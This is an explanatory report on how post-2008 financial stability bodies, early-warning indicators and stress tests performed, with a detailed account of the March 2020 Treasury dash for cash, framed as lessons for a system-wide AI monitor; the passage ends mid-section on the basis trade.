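# Financial surprises after the post-2008 reforms and what they imply for a system-wide AI monitor

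## The system-wide monitoring built after 2008

Macroprudential supervision is the oversight of the financial system as a whole, while the older microprudential supervision deals with the soundness of individual firms. Before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, neither the United States nor Britain had made any authority responsible for macroprudential supervision. Afterwards both did, as did the European Union, and the new bodies gained more data, regular stress tests and a duty to publish their concerns.

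Four episodes between March 2020 and March 2023 surprised supervisors, even though new bodies had been created to see risk across the whole system. In the first weeks of the pandemic, investors sold even government bonds to raise cash. A year later, the collapse of Archegos, a private American investment firm, cost its banks billions of dollars. In September 2022, British pension funds sold government bonds so fast that the Bank of England stepped in to buy them. In March 2023, depositors rushed to withdraw their money from Silicon Valley Bank.

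A system-wide AI monitor would gather information across AI developers and deployers to find risks that none of them can see alone, which is much the same job as these financial bodies have. What to expect of it depends on whether the financial bodies fell short because they lacked the facts, had the facts but could not act on them, or could have acted but did not.

### What a firm-by-firm supervisor cannot see

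Tarullo, a former governor of the Federal Reserve (the US central bank), describes in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* how dedicated teams continuously watch each of the largest American banks, with access to its internal information. A team cannot learn from one bank's books how many other firms hold the same position. Suppose a bank has lent against a bond and plans to sell the bond if the borrower fails. Its supervisor checks the plan and correctly judges it sound for that bank alone. But if twenty lenders have the same plan for the same bond, none of them will get the price it expected, because the others will be selling too.

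Funding works in a similar way. *Financial Stability Monitoring* (Adrian, Covitz and Liang, 2013), which set out the Federal Reserve's approach, notes that one institution can cut its costs by relying on short-term market borrowing without weakening the system, but that it is far more dangerous when many do so. Firms may not correct this themselves, because each may expect to get out before the trouble starts. Risk can also build along a chain of loans, when money that savers can withdraw at short notice ends up in assets that can't be sold quickly. *The contribution of the Financial Policy Committee to UK financial stability* (Bennett, Coppins and colleagues, 2024) describes chains in which each firm appears to fund long-term assets with short-term money only to a small degree, while the system as a whole does so heavily.

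The law also left a gap. A bank's hedge fund client might answer to a different agency, or to none. In a consultation on its reforms, the UK government (2012) conceded that under the old British arrangements no authority had the responsibility or the means to deal with risks that emerge only in aggregate.

### How a small loss becomes a forced sale

Leverage is the ratio of the assets an investor controls to the investor's own money. For example, a fund that controls $100 million of bonds with $5 million of its own money has leverage of 20. It raises the other $95 million through repo, in which it sells the bonds to a lender and agrees to buy them back soon, often the next day, at a slightly higher price. This amounts to a short-term loan secured by the bonds. The lender advances only 95 cents for each dollar of bonds to protect itself against a fall in their price.

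Now the bonds lose 2%. They are worth $98 million, the debt is still $95 million, and the fund's own money has shrunk from $5 million to $3 million. At 95 cents on the dollar, the lender will finance only $93.1 million, so it demands the other $1.9 million in cash or collateral, which is known as a margin call. If the fund has no spare cash, it must sell bonds. With $3 million of its own money and a leverage of 20, it can hold only $60 million of bonds, so the 2% fall in price forces it to sell $38 million, almost two-fifths of its holding. If the lender gets nervous and lends only 90 cents on the dollar, the fund can keep just $30 million of bonds and must sell $68 million.

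Selling on that scale lowers the price again and triggers margin calls for other leveraged owners of the same bonds, who then sell too, in what is called a fire sale. In his speech *Monitoring the financial system*, Bernanke (2013), then chairman of the Federal Reserve, recalled that repo lenders before 2008 had treated these loans as nearly risk-free. When doubts about the collateral arose, some lenders demanded much more margin, but more of them stopped lending.

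Each lender in this story behaves prudently, and a supervisor responsible for that lender alone would approve. A clearing house, which stands between the buyer and the seller of a contract and collects margin from both, can also protect itself in a way that passes losses to other firms. Adrian and colleagues note that margin protects the clearing house from its members' losses, but that a change in margin requirements can set off a fire sale as members rush to raise cash.

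### Who could act and who could only warn

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), founded in 2009, coordinates the work of national authorities and of the international bodies that write financial standards. The FSB's *Holistic Review of the March Market Turmoil* (2020) states on its opening pages that the board's decisions have no legal force. The FSB can study a weakness, agree a remedy and track who adopts it, but national authorities have to put the remedy into effect.

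The US Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The Treasury Secretary chairs it, and its other voting members are the heads of the federal financial regulators and an independent insurance expert. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025) explains that FSOC cannot impose requirements on any firm, market or product. When it finds a threat, it recommends that a member agency act, or that Congress act if no agency has the authority, but neither has to follow the recommendation. In fifteen years, FSOC had used its formal procedure for recommending new rules to an agency once, in 2012, for money market funds, which are pools of short-term loans that investors treat much like bank deposits. Even then, according to the Congressional Research Service, the head of the securities regulator reportedly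 asked for the recommendation because most of the regulator's commissioners would not vote for reform.

FSOC's one strong power is to designate a non-bank financial firm as so important to the system that the Federal Reserve should supervise it. Designation requires a two-thirds vote that must include the Treasury Secretary. FSOC has designated four firms: the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife, and the lender GE Capital. By 2018, a court had struck down MetLife's designation and FSOC had released the other three. The Federal Reserve never finished writing the special rules for these firms. FSOC has never designated a hedge fund, asset manager or securities firm.

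Designation had some effect. GE Capital sold $272 billion of assets and cut its short-term funding by 86% before FSOC removed its designation. Prudential, however, had grown by the time FSOC declared it safe. The Congressional Research Service weighs three explanations for why no non-bank is now designated: none is large enough to matter, FSOC's members do not believe in the tool, or the tool proved politically impossible to use. It finds a good deal of support for the last. Four firms could each complain of unfair treatment, and the insurance industry could present designation as federal intrusion into a business that states regulate. Administrations have since raised and lowered the threshold for designation. American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* reports on the latest proposal to raise it, which the Financial Stability Oversight Council (2026) was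 still working to finalise in July 2026.

Alongside FSOC, Congress set up the Office of Financial Research to collect and standardise data. The Office only has the authority to subpoena data and make rules about data. Congress also required FSOC, when considering a firm for designation, to use information that is already public or held by a regulator before asking the firm for more. The Office's resources have varied with the political cycle. Its budget roughly doubled between 2019 and 2024, to $119 million, but current plans would leave it with fewer staff in 2026 than at any time since its first years. No director has served a full six-year term.

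The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) can only warn and recommend. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), those who receive a recommendation must report what they have done about it and justify any inaction, which the Banco de España's *European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB)* sums up as "act or explain". The Board's access to data on individual firms is also limited. The EU's supervisory authorities normally give it aggregate data that do not identify individual firms. To get data on a particular firm, the Board must explain why that firm matters to the system, and the authority concerned can ask for more justification before any data are shared. Aggregate data work well for some purposes but are poor at revealing that one firm holds most of a risk.

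Britain gave its body more power. The Financial Policy Committee (FPC) sits inside the Bank of England, under the Governor, and can issue Directions that the country's two main financial regulators must obey. Parliament allows Directions on only a few subjects: the capital that banks hold against particular kinds of lending, limits on bank leverage, and limits on mortgage lending. On anything else the FPC makes Recommendations, and the two regulators must comply or explain why not. In 2014, for example, it recommended that loans of 4.5 times the borrower's income or more should make up no more than 15% of a lender's new mortgages, and the regulators implemented this. Bennett and colleagues count 24 Recommendations between 2013, when the committee took statutory form, and September 2024. The duty to comply or explain does not extend to other public bodies, such as the pensions regulator.

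Real authority to compel was therefore scarce, and most of it concerned banks.

### The instruments

The best known of the new tools is the annual stress test. Officials specify a bad scenario, such as a deep recession with a collapse in house prices, and the bank and its supervisors separately estimate the bank's losses, income and remaining capital (the shareholders' money that absorbs losses). They then publish the results. The first tests established the method's reputation. In late 2008 all the largest American banks counted as well capitalised under the existing rules, but a few months later the tests showed that they needed another $185 billion of common equity to keep lending through a severe recession.

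Because supervisors test the large banks at the same time against the same scenario, they can add up the results to get some idea of the condition of the banking sector. The total includes only direct losses. Cook (2026), in *Reflections on Financial Stability*, a speech by the Federal Reserve governor who chairs its financial stability committee, confirms that the tests do not model second-round effects, such as the harm to other firms when a bank dumps bonds to save itself. Federal Reserve staff study these effects in a separate, looser exercise, working through what banks, funds and dealers might do to one another after a shock. Cook acknowledges that staff often lack detailed data on who is exposed to what and sometimes have to make informed guesses.

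The countercyclical buffer is an extra layer of capital that regulators can raise as risks build up and cut when losses arrive, so that banks can absorb the losses without cutting back lending. The FPC reviews the British buffer every quarter. Tucker, Hall and Pattani (2013), in *Macroprudential policy at the Bank of England*, expected it to be zero whenever threats looked low. The committee now treats about 2% as the neutral setting, so banks hold some extra capital even if the committee has missed a risk. According to the Federal Reserve's *Purpose and Framework*, the Fed uses its assessment of financial weaknesses to help set the American buffer, but it had never raised that buffer above zero before the pandemic. In both countries, the buffer strengthens banks but not leveraged funds.

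Other tools were meant to show regulators what went on outside the banks. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, and before 2008 firms traded many of them privately. In 2009 the leading governments agreed that firms should report these contracts to central databases and pass the standardised ones through clearing houses. The data made it possible to map who traded with whom. Adrian and colleagues cite a study of contracts that insure against default, based on positions in 2010, which found clearing houses at the centre of the network, the big dealers closely tied to one another, and most investors dealing mainly with a single dealer. That dealer can see most of what such a client is doing, but if a client spreads the same bet over several dealers, only somebody who can combine their records can see the whole bet.

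Hedge funds also came under reporting rules. Since 2012, advisers to larger American private funds have had to file a confidential return, Form PF, on their funds' borrowing and investments, and the biggest hedge fund advisers file every quarter. In 2010 the Federal Reserve began a quarterly survey of the terms on which dealers lend to investors. Bernanke said the Fed had previously had very little information on the subject. These changes were a large improvement, but they relied on quarterly filings and surveys, while a margin call may have to be met the same day.

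Finally, the authorities publish regular reports, with the FPC issuing a stability report twice a year, FSOC the annual report the law requires, and the Federal Reserve its own stability report since November 2018. A public warning can sometimes achieve what a rule would. Before Britain left the European Union, the FPC kept a running checklist of what governments and firms had to settle to avoid disruption, and Bennett and colleagues consider it an important way to direct attention. But Tucker and colleagues had earlier concluded that warnings alone did not always suffice before 2008, and gave this as the reason for the FPC's stronger powers. FSOC's annual report illustrates the problem. It runs to hundreds of pages, many of its topics return each year, and its most common advice to the agencies is to keep monitoring an issue or continue existing policy. The Congressional Research Service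 judges that this may have helped coordination but has not created urgency.

### The money moved to firms with fewer rules

While governments were strengthening the banks, the share of global financial assets held by non-banks, such as investment funds, insurers, pension funds and hedge funds, rose from 42% in 2008 to almost half by 2018. Investment funds alone grew from roughly $21 trillion to $53 trillion over that decade. The Financial Stability Board attributes their growth to ageing populations saving more, to low interest rates that sent investors looking for better returns, and to the reforms, which may have made bank lending relatively more expensive.

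Economists had foreseen this. In 2013, Adrian and colleagues warned that tighter bank rules might push activity towards firms those rules did not cover, and Bernanke said that financial activity tends to migrate to where regulation is lighter. In 2015 Stanley Fischer, then vice chair of the Federal Reserve, argued, as Cook recalls, that the gaps in data on these firms were themselves a source of systemic risk, but the gaps remained.

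Non-banks differ from banks in more than how heavily they are regulated. Many borrow little, and a pension fund that can wait thirty years may steady a market by buying when others sell. Problems arise when such a firm needs cash at once. In *The Financial Stability Board's roadmap for addressing NBFI vulnerabilities* (NBFI stands for non-bank financial intermediation), Quarles (2020) observed that insurers, pension funds and clearing houses had come to rely more on dollar funding but lacked the backstops, such as central bank lending, that banks can use in a crisis. Three of the four episodes centred on non-banks. The exception, Silicon Valley Bank, was a bank under direct supervision, so a lack of legal authority cannot explain all four.

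### Shocks, vulnerabilities and a fair test

The monitors never set out to predict events like a pandemic or a British budget, so missing them does not mean the monitors failed. The Federal Reserve's *Framework* (2021) separates shocks, the events that start a crisis, from vulnerabilities, the standing weaknesses that make a shock worse. It describes shocks as typically surprises, and they can come from anywhere, often from outside finance. Vulnerabilities take time to build, so monitors have a chance of finding them. Bernanke defended this approach with the example of American subprime mortgages, a relatively small market whose losses would have mattered far less without the fragile short-term funding behind them. He admitted that neither the Federal Reserve nor economists in general had predicted the subprime crisis.

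Adrian and colleagues express the idea through the price of risk, roughly the extra return that investors demand for holding risky assets. Call this price *p*, the size of the shock *s*, and the vulnerability of the system *v*. They make three assumptions:

1. *p* rises with *s*.
2. *p* rises more steeply with *s* when *v* is high.
3. When *s* is small, *p* is lower the higher *v* is.

If one plots *p* against *s* for a fragile system and a sturdy one, the two lines cross. On the calm side of the crossing, heavy borrowing and short-term funding make credit cheaper in the fragile system. On the other side, the price of risk in the fragile system rises sharply.

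For anyone running a monitor, calm markets are not evidence of safety and may be a sign of danger. In the years before 2008, market volatility was low, lenders charged little extra for risk, and banks' regulatory capital ratios were high. Acting early is also awkward, because reducing a vulnerability visibly makes credit more expensive right away, while the benefit appears only if a large shock arrives.

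The monitoring programme set out by Adrian and colleagues tracks leverage, short-term funding of long-term assets, interconnection and complexity in four parts of the economy: large financial firms, lending outside the banks, asset markets, and households and businesses. The Federal Reserve's current stability report uses a simpler list of asset prices, borrowing by households and businesses, leverage in the financial sector, and funding risk. The Fed judges whether each is high or low by historical standards.

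The fair test of the monitors in each episode is therefore whether they saw the weakness, not whether they foresaw the trigger. Officials count as having seen a weakness only if they knew roughly how big it was and who was exposed, and thought it more pressing than the other items on the list. A mention in a report is not enough, because a report of several hundred pages will mention most of the things that later go wrong.

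A monitor still has to take some account of shocks. Cook points out that officials will weigh the same vulnerabilities differently if they fear a sudden fall in asset prices, or if they think a recession is more likely than a burst of inflation. A bank that holds a lot of long-term government bonds looks safe to someone worried about recession, when such bonds usually gain value, but much less safe to someone who expects interest rates to rise.

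## What early-warning indicators could predict by 2019

An early-warning indicator is a number, usually calculated from debt or prices, that tends to be high in the years before a banking crisis. By 2019 economists had tested such indicators on dozens of past crises, and the best did much better than chance. But they also raised many false alarms, and economists had designed them to detect slow credit booms rather than sudden shortages of cash.

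### Building and scoring an indicator

The best-known indicator is the credit-to-GDP gap. To calculate it, economists divide the total debt of a country's households and non-financial businesses by GDP, then subtract the ratio's slow-moving trend. They subtract the trend because the ratio tends to rise over the decades as more people can get mortgages and more firms can borrow, which need not be dangerous. If debt is 150% of GDP and the trend is 138%, the gap is 12 percentage points.

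Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann, in *Early warning indicators of banking crises*, a 2018 study from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, describe the standard method. Write *y* for the debt ratio in each quarter *t* and *τ* for the trend. The trend is the line that minimises

Σ(*y*ₜ − *τ*ₜ)² + *λ* Σ[(*τ*ₜ₊₁ − *τ*ₜ) − (*τ*ₜ − *τ*ₜ₋₁)]²

The first sum grows when the trend departs from the data, and the second grows when the trend's slope changes. A large *λ* therefore gives a very smooth trend. Economists who study ordinary business cycles set *λ* at 1,600 for quarterly data. The credit gap uses 400,000, on the assumption that financial cycles last about four times as long (the conversion rule gives 1,600 × 4⁴ = 409,600). The trend for each quarter uses only the data up to that quarter, because a trend fitted afterwards would reflect the bust, which officials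 could not have known about at the time.

The next step is to choose a threshold above which the gap counts as an alarm. Britain had banking crises in 1991 and 2007. A threshold of 9 points would have given an alarm in the three years before each, along with some false alarms. A higher threshold would have given fewer false alarms, but anything above 11.5 would have missed the 2007 crisis. A threshold below 9 would only have added false alarms.

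With more countries, the choice of threshold is less clear-cut because nobody knows exactly how much worse it is to miss a crisis than to raise a false alarm. Aldasoro and his co-authors require an indicator to catch at least two-thirds of crises, and pick the threshold with the fewest false alarms relative to crises caught. For the credit gap, this again gives 9 points. In data from 42 economies, mostly starting in 1980, the gap exceeded that level at some point in the three years before 24 of 30 crises. Their figures imply that it was also above that level in about a fifth of calm quarters. Some of these false alarms were early warnings, since the gap often passes the threshold five to seven years before a crisis.

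*Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (Drehmann and Juselius, 2014) compared the credit gap with other indicators by how well they met policymakers' needs. A warning has to come at least a year ahead, because data arrive late and banks get a year to meet a higher capital buffer. If it comes more than about five years ahead, political support for restraint may run out while the boom goes on. Officials also need a signal that does not keep switching on and off. The credit gap and the debt service ratio (the share of income that borrowers spend on interest and repayments) performed best. In the 2013 working paper version, the credit gap worked best at longer horizons and the debt service ratio at shorter ones.

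A 2012 draft of the same study, *Improving EWIs for banking crises*, covered 27 economies and 25 crises. It scored each indicator by the probability that it is higher in a random quarter from the run-up to a crisis than in a random calm quarter. A useless indicator scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The credit gap scored 0.93, the debt service ratio 0.91, property prices 0.80 and GDP growth 0.75. For comparison, a common blood test for prostate cancer scores about 0.80, according to the draft.

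These scores make the indicators look better than they are, because a warning counted as correct if a crisis came at any time in the next five years. When Drehmann and Juselius tested each quarter before a crisis separately, the credit gap scored around 0.8, and GDP growth lost nearly all its apparent predictive power. Using later data, Aldasoro and his co-authors found similar scores for the credit gap, between 0.75 and 0.81 in each of the twelve quarters before a crisis. International bank regulators consider the gap reliable enough to use as the starting point for setting the countercyclical buffer.

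### Credit booms combined with asset-price booms

*Predictable Financial Crises*, by Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022), provides the strongest evidence that crises are foreseeable. It appeared after the first two of the four episodes, but its data end in 2016, so a central bank could have done much the same calculation by 2019. The paper challenges a view common among the officials who handled the 2008 crisis. Timothy Geithner, who became US Treasury Secretary in 2009, had written that crises "cannot be reliably anticipated or preempted".

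Greenwood and colleagues identified 50 crises in data from 42 countries from 1950 onwards. They counted a crisis when a country's bank shares fell by more than 30% amid widespread bank failures, or when there was a severe run on bank funding. Credit growth alone predicted these crises only weakly. When private debt relative to GDP grew one standard deviation faster over three years, the chance of a crisis in the next three years rose by about 5 percentage points.

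Combining credit and asset prices gave much stronger results. A country was in the "red zone" for business lending if, over the previous three years, growth in business debt relative to GDP was in the top fifth of the whole sample and growth in share prices was in the top third. In practice, this meant that debt had risen by at least 9 percentage points of GDP and share prices by roughly 30% after inflation. The household version used household debt and house prices.

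A crisis began within three years in 45% of the country-years in the business red zone and 37% of those in the household red zone, against about 7% in normal times. For businesses, the rate was only 19% when debt grew fast but share prices were weak, and 11% when share prices boomed but debt growth was middling. Greenwood and colleagues interpret the combination of fast debt growth and booming asset prices as a sign that lenders have become too willing to lend.

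Some of this result could reflect hindsight, because the cut-offs for "fast" growth came from the full sample, including years that officials could not yet have seen. With cut-offs based only on earlier years, crisis risk rose by 34 percentage points instead of 38 for business lending, and by 24 instead of 30 for household lending. The pattern also held in data ending in 2000, before the global crisis that accounts for many of the cases.

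The sample is still smaller than it looks. A crisis followed 34 of the 75 country-years in the business red zone, but these are often consecutive years in the same country. Denmark, for example, was in the zone in 2005, 2006 and 2007, before a single crisis in 2008. Greenwood and colleagues adjust their significance tests for this, but the 45% remains an estimate from a few dozen booms.

The United States was in the household red zone from 2002 to 2006. After accounting for how many other countries were also overheating, Greenwood and colleagues estimated the US risk of a crisis within three years at 31% in 2002, rising to 51% in 2006. The crisis came in 2007, so the 2002 and 2003 alarms were false under the three-year rule. An official who acted on the first alarm would have had to defend the decision for five years while house prices rose.

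### False alarms and their cost

Because crises are rare, an early-warning indicator can raise an alarm before most crises even if few of its alarms are followed by one.

In Greenwood and colleagues' data, a crisis begins in about 4% of country-years. At that rate, 1,000 country-years would include 40 crises and 960 calm years. An indicator that catches 80% of the crises and gives a false alarm in 15% of the calm years would produce 32 correct alarms and 144 false ones, so about 18% of its alarms would be right. Halving the rate of false alarms would raise that share to 31%. For half of the alarms to be right, the indicator could give a false alarm in no more than 3.3% of calm years.

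The answer also depends on how long officials are willing to wait. About 12% of country-years in the same data fall within the three years before a crisis. If the indicator is on in 80% of those years and in 15% of the rest, 1,000 country-years now give 96 correct alarms and 132 false ones, so 42% of alarms are correct. This is close to Aldasoro and colleagues' rule of thumb that a crisis follows about half the time once an indicator passes its threshold. The share is higher only because the prediction is less precise about when the crisis will come, not because the indicator has improved.

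Greenwood and colleagues measured the same trade-off for several versions of their alarm. The "yellow zone" uses looser cut-offs, requiring debt growth in the top two-fifths and price growth in the top two-thirds.

| Alarm | Crises caught | Calm years with no alarm in the previous three years | Alarms followed by a crisis within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business red zone | 40% | 89% | 45% |
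| Household red zone | 48% | 84% | 37% |
| Either red zone | 64% | 79% | 36% |
| Both red zones | 16% | 97% | 79% |
| Either yellow zone | 82% | 41% | 20% |

When both red zones are on at once, a crisis usually follows, but this happened before only seven crises. The yellow zone caught 41 of the 50 crises, and seven of the nine it missed came soon after an earlier crisis, before credit and prices had time to boom again. Catching that many crises meant that four out of five alarms were false.

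An alarm that is usually false may still be worth acting on. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is right, *B* the benefit of acting before a real crisis, and *C* the cost of acting when no crisis is coming. Acting is worthwhile if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. For the indicator with 32 correct alarms and 144 false ones, *B* must be more than 4.5 times *C*. Greenwood and colleagues, drawing on a review of earlier studies, assume that a crisis costs one and a half years of GDP, mostly in permanently lost output. If early action saved a tenth of that, or 15% of a year's GDP, it would be worthwhile as long as acting on a false alarm cost less than 3.3% of GDP. Using a fuller version of this calculation, they conclude that never acting makes sense only if acting on false alarms is extremely expensive.

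The weak point is the size of *B* and *C*. Greenwood and colleagues acknowledge that there are no rigorous estimates of how much a given measure reduces the damage from a crisis, or of what it costs in a calm year. They find that growth after a false alarm was about normal, and take this as a hint that false alarms cost little. But growth after booms that ended without a crisis does not show how much growth a government would have given up by restraining those booms.

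### Stress tests and market prices

Stress tests had a poor record of finding weaknesses before 2008, even though they use the banks' own balance sheets. *Macro stress tests and crises* (Alfaro and Drehmann, 2009) reports that few if any of the system-wide tests run before the crisis found significant vulnerabilities. To find out why, the paper compares the results of simple stress tests with what happened in a large number of historical banking crises.

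One reason was that the tests assumed a recession comes first and bank losses follow, but in many real crises output was still growing when the banks got into trouble. Another was that the scenarios were too mild. Designers base them on past experience, and unless the economy was already weak, the vast majority of such scenarios would have been less severe than what followed. The statistical links between the economy and bank losses also tended to break down under stress.

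*Stress-testing macro stress testing* (Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis, 2012) concludes that macro stress tests, with the methods of the time, were ill-suited to finding vulnerabilities while things seemed calm. The paper describes well-designed tests as quite effective for managing a crisis that has already begun, which fits the success of the American tests of 2009. A severe recession was already under way by then, and the tests were useful for determining which banks needed capital and how much.

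Other indicators use market prices, which are available every day. SRISK uses a bank's share price, size and debt to estimate how much capital it would lack after a severe fall in the stock market. CoVaR estimates how much worse the whole system's losses could be when a particular firm is in distress. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, give a reason to distrust any measure of systemic risk built mainly on past prices. They distinguish between the risk statisticians can estimate from past price movements and the risk that arises when firms under stress react to one another, each trying to save itself. The second kind causes the damage in a crisis, and it hardly shows up in prices until the stress begins.

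This objection is theoretical, not based on a test of how SRISK or CoVaR performed, but it fits the deceptively calm markets before 2008. The red zone avoids part of the problem because it treats a long rise in both prices and debt as a warning rather than a sign of health.

### Rare crises and recurring weaknesses

Danielsson and Uthemann make a broader case against early warning. They start with the shortage of examples, since a typical rich country has a systemic crisis in one year out of 43. Each crisis also differs in its details. In 2008 a crucial detail was that banks had kept the safest and the riskiest slices of securities made from American subprime mortgages, where their risk models were poor. That was obvious afterwards, but beforehand it was one of a vast number of things an analyst might have examined.

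Monitoring every weakness would not solve this. A monitor that tracked 100 independent weaknesses, each with a 5% false alarm rate per year, would produce about five false alarms in a typical calm year. Danielsson and Uthemann expect a real system to produce a very large number of alerts, most of them false, and say that supervision on that scale could stifle useful risk-taking. In *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* (2025), they add that authorities learn from each crisis and guard against a repeat, so the next one tends to start where supervisors are not looking. Applying this to regulators' own use of AI, they expect it to do well at supervising individual firms, where data is plentiful and the rules are stable, but to have no inherent advantage over people in spotting the next systemic crisis.

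But Danielsson and Uthemann also hold that the same three weaknesses lie behind every crisis: high leverage, the rush into the safest and most easily sold assets when firms fear for their survival, and a system so opaque that firms stop trusting each other. If so, a monitor can look for these weaknesses without knowing the details. The United States was in the household red zone from 2002, and working that out required only figures on household debt and house prices, not a list of who held which slice of which security. Aldasoro and colleagues cite evidence that similar measures of credit have had predictive power since at least the 1870s.

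Both sides can be right, because they mean different kinds of warning. A rough alarm is enough to justify raising capital requirements for all banks. But a supervisor cannot use it to identify which fund to call or which contract to worry about, and most of the surprises that Danielsson and Uthemann describe called for a warning that specific.

They go too far in calling it almost axiomatic that crises surprise the authorities, on the grounds that authorities that saw one coming would have prevented it. This assumes officials act on what they see, and the limited powers of most post-2008 bodies are a reason to doubt that. The data also leave out crises that officials did prevent, as Danielsson (2025) points out in *AI and financial stability*. The same problem affects the indicators. Drehmann and Juselius note in their draft that if banks built up enough capital whenever the credit gap was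 high, the gap would stop predicting crises, which would be a success.

### Slow credit booms and sudden shortages of cash

The indicators are meant to detect the kind of trouble that led to the 2008 crisis, in which households and businesses borrow too much over several years and banks then suffer the losses. Aldasoro and colleagues state that their indicators capture only the vulnerabilities that come with this cycle, and that nobody should expect them to predict the date of a crisis.

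In June 2017, the latest date in the study, the credit gap was −6.9 points in the United States and −17.7 in Britain, both below the thresholds of 4 for an amber alert and 9 for a red one. The debt service ratio was also below its long-run average in both countries. The clearest warnings were for Canada, China and Hong Kong.

These readings partly reflect the method. The trend moves so slowly that the boom before 2008 was still keeping it high, so even a sizeable rise in debt would have looked harmless. British debt would have had to rise by almost 27 percentage points of GDP more than the trend to set off a red alert. But the readings were not absurd, since neither country was having a household or business borrowing boom like that of the mid-2000s.

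The credit gap leaves out most of the borrowing that mattered in the first three episodes. It counts what households and non-financial businesses owe, but not a hedge fund's repo loans, the leverage in a family office's swaps or a pension fund's borrowing through a specialised fund, because these are debts or contracts between financial firms. For Greenwood and colleagues, a crisis also requires a collapse in bank shares with widespread failures, or a severe run on bank funding, so an episode that a central bank cuts short by buying bonds may not count.

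A credit boom takes years to develop, so quarterly figures are frequent enough to follow it, but a margin call can leave a leveraged fund short of cash within a day. To judge that danger in advance, a supervisor needs to know how much the fund has borrowed, how quickly its lenders can ask for more collateral, how much cash it has ready, and how many others would have to sell the same assets on the same day.

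## March 2020: investors sell even government bonds for cash

In March 2020 many investors needed cash at the same time, and many of them tried to raise it by selling US government bonds, known as Treasuries. Investors normally buy these bonds in a crisis. Funds, companies and foreign central banks hold them as a reserve because they expect to be able to sell them on any day at close to the quoted price, but for about two weeks they could not count on doing so.

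### From a flight to safety to a dash for cash

American and European share prices reached record highs on 19 February. Two days later Italy locked down several northern towns, and investors at first did what they had done in earlier crises, selling shares and risky corporate bonds and buying government bonds. The yield on the ten-year Treasury, which falls when the bond's price rises, dropped from about 1.5% at the start of February to 0.57% on 9 March, according to the Financial Stability Board's review of the episode.

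After 9 March, Treasury prices fell along with share prices. Vissing-Jorgensen's *The Treasury market in spring 2020 and the response of the Federal Reserve* (2021) reports that the ten-year yield rose by 0.64 percentage points between 9 and 18 March. A rise of that size lowers the price of a ten-year bond by about 6%. The paper rules out fear of default or inflation as the main cause, and investors were selling because they needed cash.

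The Financial Stability Board calls this second phase the dash for cash. It dates the phase from about 11 March, when the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, but says the exact turning point is hard to identify. On Sunday 15 March, the Federal Reserve cut interest rates by a full percentage point and announced it would buy $500 billion of Treasuries and $200 billion of mortgage bonds. The next day, American shares fell 12%, their worst day since 1987.

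Market depth is the quantity of a bond that traders stand ready to buy or sell near the current price. It fell 93% from its February average for the ten-year Treasury and 76% for the thirty-year bond, both to the lowest levels on record, according to International Monetary Fund (IMF) figures cited by the Financial Stability Board. An investor who could have sold $100 million of ten-year bonds near the quoted price in February could have sold only $7 million after the drop.

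### Why so many investors needed cash at once

Companies faced weeks or months without revenue. Many tried to borrow in the markets, found lenders unwilling, and turned to credit lines their banks had already promised. In the two weeks to 25 March, European and American companies drew at least $124 billion from these lines.

They could not borrow in the markets partly because of a run on money market funds. American prime funds, which lend to companies and banks, lost $125 billion in March, or 11% of their assets. Prime funds open to any institutional investor lost about 30% of their assets during the worst days, while those for households lost about 9%. Similar European funds that held dollars lost more than a quarter. Over the same month, investors put more than $800 billion into funds that held only government debt.

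A safety rule may have made the run worse. If a prime fund's easily sold assets fell below 30% of the total, the fund could charge investors for withdrawing or block withdrawals. Regulators intended this to protect the investors who stayed, but investors who saw a fund nearing the threshold had good reason to leave before it got there. No fund used these powers, and the Financial Stability Board says only that fear of them may have sped up withdrawals.

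Bond funds had a related weakness. Many let investors withdraw every day, although some of the bonds they hold seldom trade. When bond prices fall, a fund's official price can stay above what its bonds would fetch, so the first investors to leave are paid too much and the rest bear the loss. This lag was visible in mid-March, when shares in some exchange-traded funds, which trade all day, sold for well below the official value of the bonds the funds held. Investors pulled a record $109 billion out of bond funds in one week. Managers who have to pay out that quickly sell whatever they can, and Treasuries were supposed to be the easiest to sell.

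Margin calls added to the demand for cash. Variation margin covers each day's gains and losses on a contract. It moves cash from losers to winners without changing the total, but the losers have to find the cash the same day. Initial margin is a deposit against future losses, and clearing houses raise it when prices swing more widely. Most of the increase in initial margin came between 6 and 13 March, just as the dash for cash began, and some clearing houses more than doubled their requirements from their end-2019 levels. Tools designed to smooth such increases delayed them by only a few days.

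Margin calls were probably not the largest drain on cash. In its first comparison, the Financial Stability Board estimated that the rise in initial margin equalled 2–3% of the cash available to banks in the main markets. A leveraged fund with far less cash than a bank could still struggle to meet margin calls, but the estimate suggests that the calls hurt particular firms more than they drained the whole system.

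Foreign holders sold Treasuries too. Companies outside the United States, especially in emerging markets, had borrowed heavily in dollars over the previous decade and now wanted to hold dollars. Investors withdrew a record of about $83 billion from emerging markets in March. Some central banks sold Treasuries from their reserves, probably to support their currencies or to supply dollars to local firms.

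Nearly all these sales went to dealers, which are mostly arms of large banks. A dealer buys bonds and holds them until it finds a buyer, so it needs room on its balance sheet. In *Leverage and margin spirals in fixed income markets during the Covid-19 crisis*, Schrimpf, Shin and Sushko (2020) point out that dealers' stocks of Treasuries had been swollen since 2018 because the government was issuing so much debt. Regulatory leverage limits count Treasuries like any other asset, so these stocks used up some of that room. Price swings also tightened dealers' internal risk limits, the end of the quarter was approaching, and many traders were working from home for the first time.

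Once dealers stopped absorbing the sales, the selling turned into a fire sale, with larger price swings and higher margin each forcing more sales.

### The Treasury basis trade

One group of sellers was hedge funds that had bought their Treasuries almost entirely with borrowed money. They were using the Treasury cash-futures basis trade, which exploits small differences between the current price of a Treasury and the price of a Treasury future, a contract to deliver the bond on a later date.

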